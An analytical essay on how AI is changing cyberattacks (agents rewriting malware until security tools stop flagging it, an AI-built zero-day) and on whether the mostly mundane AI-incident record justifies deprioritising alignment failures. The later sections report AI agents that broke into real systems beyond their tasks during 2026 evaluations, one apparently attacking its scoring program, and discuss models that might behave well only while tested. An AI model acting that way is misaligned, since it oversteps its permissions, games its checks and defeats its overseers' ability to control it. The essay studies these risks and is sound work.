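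Less than a year later, criminals were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, from over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, an affiliate went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

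These attacks reached many victims through one supplier, as in the Salesloft Drift campaign. But using stolen tokens is mundane, and so is most of what Anthropic describes. Anthropic argues that attention to AI-built exploits is somewhat misplaced, because the greater risk is that attackers can do everything else faster, against more targets and with fewer people.

### Staying hidden

The same report describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to avoid detection. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard, the group that guessed the password to Microsoft's test account. AI agents checked whether security products detected the operator's malware. If any did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until none did.

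In the past, each new detection forced an attacker to rebuild tools by hand, which took time and skilled labour. Automation shifts the work back to defenders, who have to write new detections for a program that keeps changing. Sophos, a British security company, found a case in which an attacker ran a dozen AI agents on a victim's network, according to Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026). Within days, the agents had produced and tested 80 modules for exploiting flaws and 70 ways of evading detection.

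Rewriting a program only helps an attacker evade defences that work by recognising the program. The Russian operator also registered its own devices in victims' systems to keep its access, and an unfamiliar registered phone led FireEye to discover the SolarWinds campaign. A defender who checks such registrations could catch the intruder however often the malware changes.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. The company also has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them. Even so, the cases are good evidence that some attackers now carry out and hide intrusions with far less labour than before.

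### The first zero-day built with AI

There is less evidence about finding secret flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web page. Several criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once.

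Google's investigators had high confidence that AI had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit had long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, which are typical of AI-written code. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

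The type of flaw makes it more plausible that AI found it. The program's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login check. Traditional scanners look for crashes and badly handled input, and this flaw involved neither. A language model can infer the developer's intent from the code and notice the contradiction. But according to Google, the best models still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

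The exploit worked only if the attacker already had a valid password, so the exotic attack still depended on a mundane one. Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered as well. The vendor has since issued a patch.

Other attackers are trying to do the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a China-linked group use Gemini, Google's model, to look for flaws in routers. CyberScoop (2026) mentions "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates" among the operations that Anthropic disrupted. If students can produce exploits in quantity, the work must have become cheaper. But a planned attack and a few attempts are much weaker evidence than the completed intrusions described above. AI has clearly made intrusions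 cheaper to run and hide, has probably made exploits cheaper to build, and is only beginning to affect the cost of finding secret flaws.

### Why breach figures have barely moved

So far these changes have had little effect on breach statistics. Mandiant reports that attackers increasingly used AI in 2025, especially early in an attack, but does not "consider 2025 to be the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Sophos's annual study of intrusions, *Nowhere, man* (2026), found no major AI-driven change in attackers' behaviour, but concluded that AI was adding "scale and noise" and making phishing faster and more polished.

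Phishing is the clearest test, because AI is good at writing persuasive messages. Of the AI-assisted break-in techniques that Anthropic recorded, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploitation of vulnerabilities. Yet phishing's share of breaches in Verizon's data stayed at 16%. Hylender and colleagues suggest that AI helps less experienced criminals write good English, but that good English may not be enough to fool more people.

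A constant share doesn't prove that AI had no effect. If AI had doubled the number of breaches by every method, each method's share would have stayed the same. AI-written phishing may also have mostly harmed individuals, whom Verizon's data leave out.

The larger problem is that the data predate the most capable models of 2026. Verizon's breaches end in October 2025, and Mandiant's cases end that December. Hylender and colleagues warn that their assessment of AI might be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Sophos (2026) is equally cautious in its separate report on AI, which finds that AI is speeding up attacks and "not inventing new attack types (at least not yet)".

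### What tests without defenders leave out

Tests of the models' abilities are more up to date than breach figures. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues described Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, as able to find and exploit vulnerabilities at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers. In September, OpenAI classed its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework.

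Doubling a model's test score doesn't necessarily halve an attacker's costs, because an attack may depend on one step that the model still can't do. A company's designation is also a judgement about what a model could do, not a count of attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models by having them attack simulated networks. If a simulation has no active defenders, nobody reads the logs, disconnects a machine or changes a stolen password, so the model can act conspicuously and retry failed steps without penalty.

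This can make a big difference. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 60% of its attempts, and each attempt takes 30 actions. In a real network, each action has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. The chance of getting through all 30 unnoticed is

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21,

so the model would succeed in only about 13% of attempts. The espionage campaign of 2025, with a handful of successes among 30 targets, suggests that real networks are indeed harder than simulated ones, though that campaign used older models.

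But many victims have no active defenders either, and hardly anyone monitors VPN gateways and other network devices. An intrusion that takes three hours may also be over before anyone reacts to an alert. An undefended simulation might be fairly realistic for a small company with no security staff.

Testing a model alone can also understate what attackers can do with it. The Chinese group in the 2025 campaign used 30 ATT&CK techniques, but Guru and colleagues found that dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. They attribute the group's unusual success to the software it built around Claude, which linked the stages of the attack and let the model decide what to do next.

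### Two forecasts

Some people expect exotic methods to become routine because models will find secret flaws for anyone who asks. This forecast resembles the last row of the cost table. Others expect AI mainly to multiply mundane attacks, while defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws first. That resembles the row above, with better defences added.

Slow patching supports the second forecast's view of attackers. About 9% of the flaw instances in Verizon's 2025 patching data, or 47 million, looked unlikely to be fixed soon. While so many known flaws remain unpatched, most attackers have little reason to look for unknown ones.

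AI also makes known flaws easier to exploit. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. If AI let an attacker strike seven days after defenders detected a flaw, instead of 28, the share of instances still unfixed would rise from 35% to between 60% and 70%. The attack would still be mundane, because a patch existed.

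The same delays make it less useful for defenders to find flaws before attackers do. Once a vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it and target everyone who hasn't installed it. Hylender and colleagues advise organisations to expect many more patches as AI-assisted discoveries become public, on top of the ones they already can't keep up with.

Developers are also slow to fix flaws. Companies with mature processes for testing their own code typically took six to seven months to fix half the flaws in the three most common categories. AI could help, and Google has built one agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them automatically. If such tools fix flaws before a company releases its code, customers don't have to patch them, so this is a much more promising use of AI than finding flaws in software that people already run.

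Defenders would also have to be very thorough. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that AI could find, and an attacker's model finds five of them at random. If the developer has already fixed 80, the attacker still has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one that is still unfixed. To reduce that chance to about 10%, the developer would have to fix 98.

Access limits could give defenders time to do this. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos-class models in the cases it published. Through Project Glasswing, it is studying what its most capable model can do in an attack before releasing it widely. It also lets approved defenders use its models for security work that it would otherwise block.

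These limits do little to stop attackers from running intrusions with AI, because the cases in Anthropic's report involved models already available to the public. The limits matter more for finding secret flaws, where the newest models seem to have the largest advantage. Attackers can also get around them. For about three weeks, one ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's stolen access key to an AI service to attack other organisations, and Google describes services that give attackers anonymous access to the best models.

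Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, could end the defenders' head start, because no company can ban a user or block a request on a computer it doesn't control. Attackers who use these models don't appear in Anthropic's data either, so a fall in recorded misuse might only mean that attackers had switched to them. Sophos already considers both the leading models and open-weight ones capable enough to do engineering work for attackers.

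For now, the evidence better fits the second forecast's view of attackers, because AI has made the steps that every intrusion needs easier but has not yet helped much with finding secret flaws. That could change quickly, and one early sign would be a sharp rise in zero-day use by financially motivated groups, which used only nine zero-days in 2025.

How long the head start needs to last depends on the product. A year would be enough to patch most ordinary computers, but some equipment will never get another patch. In 2025, scans for Verizon found between 45,000 and 50,000 obsolete wireless modems with management pages that anyone on the internet could reach. Companies often installed such modems to connect sensors at remote sites, including those of utilities and mines, and the modems are hard to replace. If AI finds a new flaw in one of them, no vendor is likely to fix it. The owner's best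 protection is to separate the modem from the rest of the network, which works even if no one knows about the flaw.

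## Do mundane AI harms so far argue against prioritising exotic alignment failures?

In the attacks described so far, people chose the goal and used AI to help reach it. An alignment failure comes from the AI system itself. Many such failures are small, like a chatbot insulting its users. In the exotic kind, a capable system evades human control, possibly with catastrophic results.

Most recorded harm from AI has ordinary causes, so some people conclude that exotic alignment failures can wait. Their reasoning resembles the argument from breach reports, but it rests on much less data.

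### What the incident records contain

Researchers mostly rely on three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. Each has its own definition of an incident, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). The AIAAIC repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

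Typical entries concern fraud, deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), biased or faulty decisions, and unreliable output. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI risks, describes the same kinds of harm.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases contain only what has become public or been volunteered. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that a case must pass to be included. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition.

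Small differences at each filter compound. A case with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six filters has a 53% chance of passing them all. At 50% per filter, the chance is only 1.6%. A dramatic failure that hurts an English-speaking customer might have the higher odds. The framework's example of a case that gets lost is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

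The counts therefore reflect which incidents people notice and report. Tesla was the most frequent deployer in the AI Incident Database, with 39 incidents, or 6%, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Car crashes happen in public, so this count is poor evidence that Tesla's AI does more harm than a bank's. Even the number of reports per incident is a bad guide to public interest, because a single volunteer often submits many of them, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains.

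The databases probably miss a lot of mundane harm, but they can also miss or mislabel alignment failures. A model that misbehaves in a company's internal test may never make the news. If an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) leaks customer data while pursuing a goal nobody gave it, a journalist may report it only as a data leak.

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. A draft code of practice also commits them to explaining the chain of events and the root cause, which would make it easier to tell an alignment failure from a software bug.

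### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Machine-learning researchers have already had a similar argument about adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In the best-known kind, the attacker takes an image *x* with the correct label *y* and looks for a small change *δ* that makes the model as wrong as possible:

choose *δ* to maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), with the size of *δ* below *ε*.

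Here *L* measures the model's error and *ε* is the largest change allowed. Attackers usually search by computing the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the error. The model labels the two images differently, though a person may see no difference between them.

Many researchers built defences against such changes and justified them on security grounds. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change, but found no compelling example. A common example was an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can also crop the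 picture to evade a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind.

Apruzzese and colleagues gave this complaint a slogan in the title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apruzzese's team studied 100 web pages that might have been designed to trick a machine-learning phishing detector. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and stretching logos.

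Bullwinkel's team, which tests Microsoft's own AI products by attacking them, reached a similar conclusion after more than 80 operations. Simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. One model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the testers wrote the same instructions on top of an image. In another product, the testers got in through an outdated video-processing component, a mundane flaw unrelated to the model. As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

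This is a good precedent for people who distrust exotic threats. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used much the same unrealistic rules. But a defence that stops only today's attacks may not last. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes new attacks that defeated seven of nine recently published defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that attackers use simple methods because current models are easy to trick, and models could become harder to trick.

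The parallel with alignment is weaker than it looks. Attackers avoid gradients when they have an easier way to get what they want, but an alignment failure needs no outside attacker, so we can't infer from attackers' preferences how often it will happen. Its frequency depends on how developers train their systems and what they let those systems do. One of Gilmer and colleagues' rules still applies to alignment: people who study a threat for security reasons should be able to give at least one realistic example of it.

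### The case for present harms first

Present harms have identifiable victims. A faulty program that accuses innocent people of benefit fraud can ruin them even if it has no goals of its own. Raji and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that people debating AI too often assume that it works, when many systems fail at the job they were sold for. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most AI safety researchers assume a malicious user and overlook accidental failures.

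In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

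They also doubt that a dangerous system would ever get much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. An AI system must perform well on many such small tasks before anyone lets it make important decisions, so systems that take instructions too literally should fail early, when their failures do little harm.

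A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on protections outside the model, such as financial controls and secure infrastructure.

They argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than an AI takeover. These harms come from people using AI to pursue their own interests, so they don't require a new kind of machine.

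The two sets of priorities can also conflict. Limiting powerful models to a few closely supervised companies might help to contain a dangerous system, but it would concentrate power. Making models widely available would spread power but might make a dangerous system harder to contain. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that restrictions based on harms that have not yet happened need a stronger justification than other rules. They would rather pay to protect schools, hospitals and power grids, which helps wherever an attack comes from.

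### The case for preparing for rare failures

The main counterargument is that people may not get a second chance after an exotic alignment failure. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that humanity could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that this could lead to large-scale loss of life or human extinction. If they are right, it would be a serious mistake to wait for the first case to appear in a database before acting.

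The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. If a disaster would kill eight billion people, even a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average.

He compares the dispute over AI with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100.

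The shuttle's record could not settle this. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but with a 1 in 100 risk per launch, the chance of 24 safe flights is

0.99^24 ≈ 0.79.

So the record was almost as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. The engineers had better evidence, because they knew how the seals behaved.

Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has good statistics on AI catastrophes. He replies that this is normal for new risks, and that decision-makers often have to use experts' rough judgements. The second, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anybody could demand anything by describing a terrible enough disaster with a tiny probability. He replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are not tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes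 such as human extinction.

That answer depends heavily on how much weight a survey of opinions deserves. A Challenger engineer had designed the part in question, whereas these researchers were judging a kind of AI nobody has built. Price's principle can also help us judge when not to dismiss a risk, but not how much to spend on it. Someone could accept everything he says and still think a particular restriction would do more harm than good.

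### Catastrophe without a takeover

Both camps usually treat present harms as separate from existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by an AI system much more intelligent than people, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

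Her main example is an imaginary 2040 in which fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, while governments watch their citizens more and more closely. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, people who can't tell real news from fake may not believe an official warning about an attack.

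Kasirzadeh describes how an initial disturbance can spread through connected systems and grow until it crosses a critical threshold, much as the failure of one power station can overload others. An incident database is badly suited to detecting this process because it lists cases separately and does not record how they interact.

If she is right, reducing fraud and disinformation now also lowers existential risk, so a count made up mostly of mundane harms is less reassuring than it seems. But her scenario is a thought experiment. It shows how such a collapse might happen but not how likely it is, and she leaves setting critical thresholds to others. Societies also recover from disruptions and adapt to them, so it is hard to know whether the damage is accumulating. Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in gradual harm but think it is unlikely to become existential.

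### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Even if both kinds of risk are real, attention is limited. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee similarly thought that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

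Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such distraction happens. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All of them then rated different outcomes of AI.

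The existential headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in a larger third experiment.

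The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction claim, that frightening headlines make the public care less about bias or jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But people can rate two risks as equally serious even when a government has to divide limited money between them. To learn whether existential risk diverts resources, researchers would have to study budgets, legislation and how officials use their time.

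The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. On average, participants thought that existential risks would have about as much impact as immediate ones if they occurred. That is odd if the participants were picturing human extinction. They may have been rating how real each problem felt.

Talking about present harms may be the better way to build support for controlling AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. This is advice on persuasion and doesn't establish which risk is larger.

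### When can past harms predict future ones?

The incident record would justify giving alignment failures low priority only if three things were true: the process that produces AI harms is stable, the reports are representative, and losses are small enough for people to learn from them. We can't judge whether the record is a good guide from survey answers, headlines or the size of a feared disaster.

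Suppose 1,000 AI systems have operated without causing a catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance of causing one, we could be 95% confident that the chance was below about 0.3%. But a 0.3% risk per system would still make at least one catastrophe about 95% likely among the next 1,000. And if the next system can do things none of the earlier ones could, the 0.3% limit doesn't apply to it.

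AI abilities can change abruptly. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of the board game Go, where within about a year AI systems went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that abilities matter less than use, and that organisations adopt AI slowly. This is a reasonable point about hospitals and banks. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual effects so far don't prove that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. I think the stronger objection is that slow adoption offers no protection during testing, when a developer can give its newest model tools and internet access long before any hospital would use it.

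People also disagree about whether the first dangerous systems would be preceded by warning signs. *It's 2030 and we fucked up how did it happen*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, lists dishonesty, disobedience and cheating on tasks among the faults of current models, and its author expects warning signs before anything much worse. Pessimists reply that a more capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, so a safety method that worked on every earlier model could still fail on the first dangerous one.

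**Representative reports.** A global catastrophe would be recorded, so its absence from the databases shows that AI has not caused one. But the databases lack near misses, especially those inside AI companies. Near misses are the most useful evidence about a disaster that has never happened, just as the behaviour of the shuttle's seals was more informative than its 24 safe flights.

People have learned a lot from mundane failures. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and that software makers responded with better testing and patching while computers remained freely available. Those losses were survivable. If a failure permanently removes people's ability to correct it, nobody can use it to improve the next system. People can still make corrections after fraud and faulty decisions, but whether they could after a loss of control is the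 question in dispute, so it can't be assumed.

Even survivable losses could become a serious burden. The US research organisation RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so that AI's value will depend partly on how much the damage reduces its benefits.

So the record is good evidence that mundane harms deserve effort now, but weak evidence that exotic failures don't. Critics can fairly reply that if a clean record counts for so little, people could justify prioritising any fear. Herley's complaint about security advice applies here too, because no number of years without such a failure would prove the fear wrong.

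The best answer is to ask, as Herley does, for a claim that could turn out to be false. "AI might destroy us" is too vague to test. "Capable agents will sometimes break into systems that nobody told them to attack, if doing so helps with their task" describes a step towards a catastrophe, and developers can check whether it happens.

### What AI agents did in 2026

It did happen in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, and another incident involved a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

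Misconfigured test environments contributed to several of these cases. For example, a test network that should be sealed off might still be connected to the internet. This cause is mundane, and the standard defences are to isolate the network, limit what the agent can reach, and check both before the test begins.

People who put present harms first can therefore claim these incidents as support. Ordinary security practice would have prevented at least some of them, and none resembled a takeover. Headlines also make the agents' intentions seem clearer than they are. An agent told to break into a target may treat a real company as part of the exercise if it can reach the company from the test network. That would be a dangerous mistake, but it wouldn't mean the agent had a goal of its own.

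Those who worry about rare failures can reply that a misconfigured network gives an agent the opportunity but doesn't explain why the agent takes it. METR described an attack aimed at the scoring program, which is hard to explain as confusion about the target. It looks more like Narayanan and Kapoor's robot stealing the paperclips. But that robot was supposed to be a simple system that would fail an early test, whereas these were leading companies' models, and they entered real systems.

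Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is still the process they describe, since the failures were discovered during testing, when developers could respond. How reassuring that is depends on how much harm an agent can do before someone stops it, and if an agent reaches outside systems during a test, the test has already failed to contain it.

How far these incidents should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely they are if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of catastrophic misalignment at 5% and thought such incidents were twice as likely if the danger was real. The odds would double from 5:95 to 10:95, so the sceptic should now put the chance at about 9.5%. Someone who thinks careless test design would have produced the same incidents either way has no reason to change their estimate. Most of the remaining disagreement is about this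 likelihood ratio, which we can't work out by counting incidents.

Because of these incidents, nobody now needs thought experiments to argue that an AI agent might break into systems without permission. The claim that such conduct would grow into a catastrophe is still speculative, because agents would have to keep their access, avoid detection and resist people's attempts to stop them.

Both sides should want much the same precautions for the next test: a properly sealed network, narrow permissions and somebody watching the logs. These are the basic controls used against intruders, applied to an AI agent. They would be less effective against a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Finding out whether a model does that takes separate research, which a budget based only on past harms would probably leave out.
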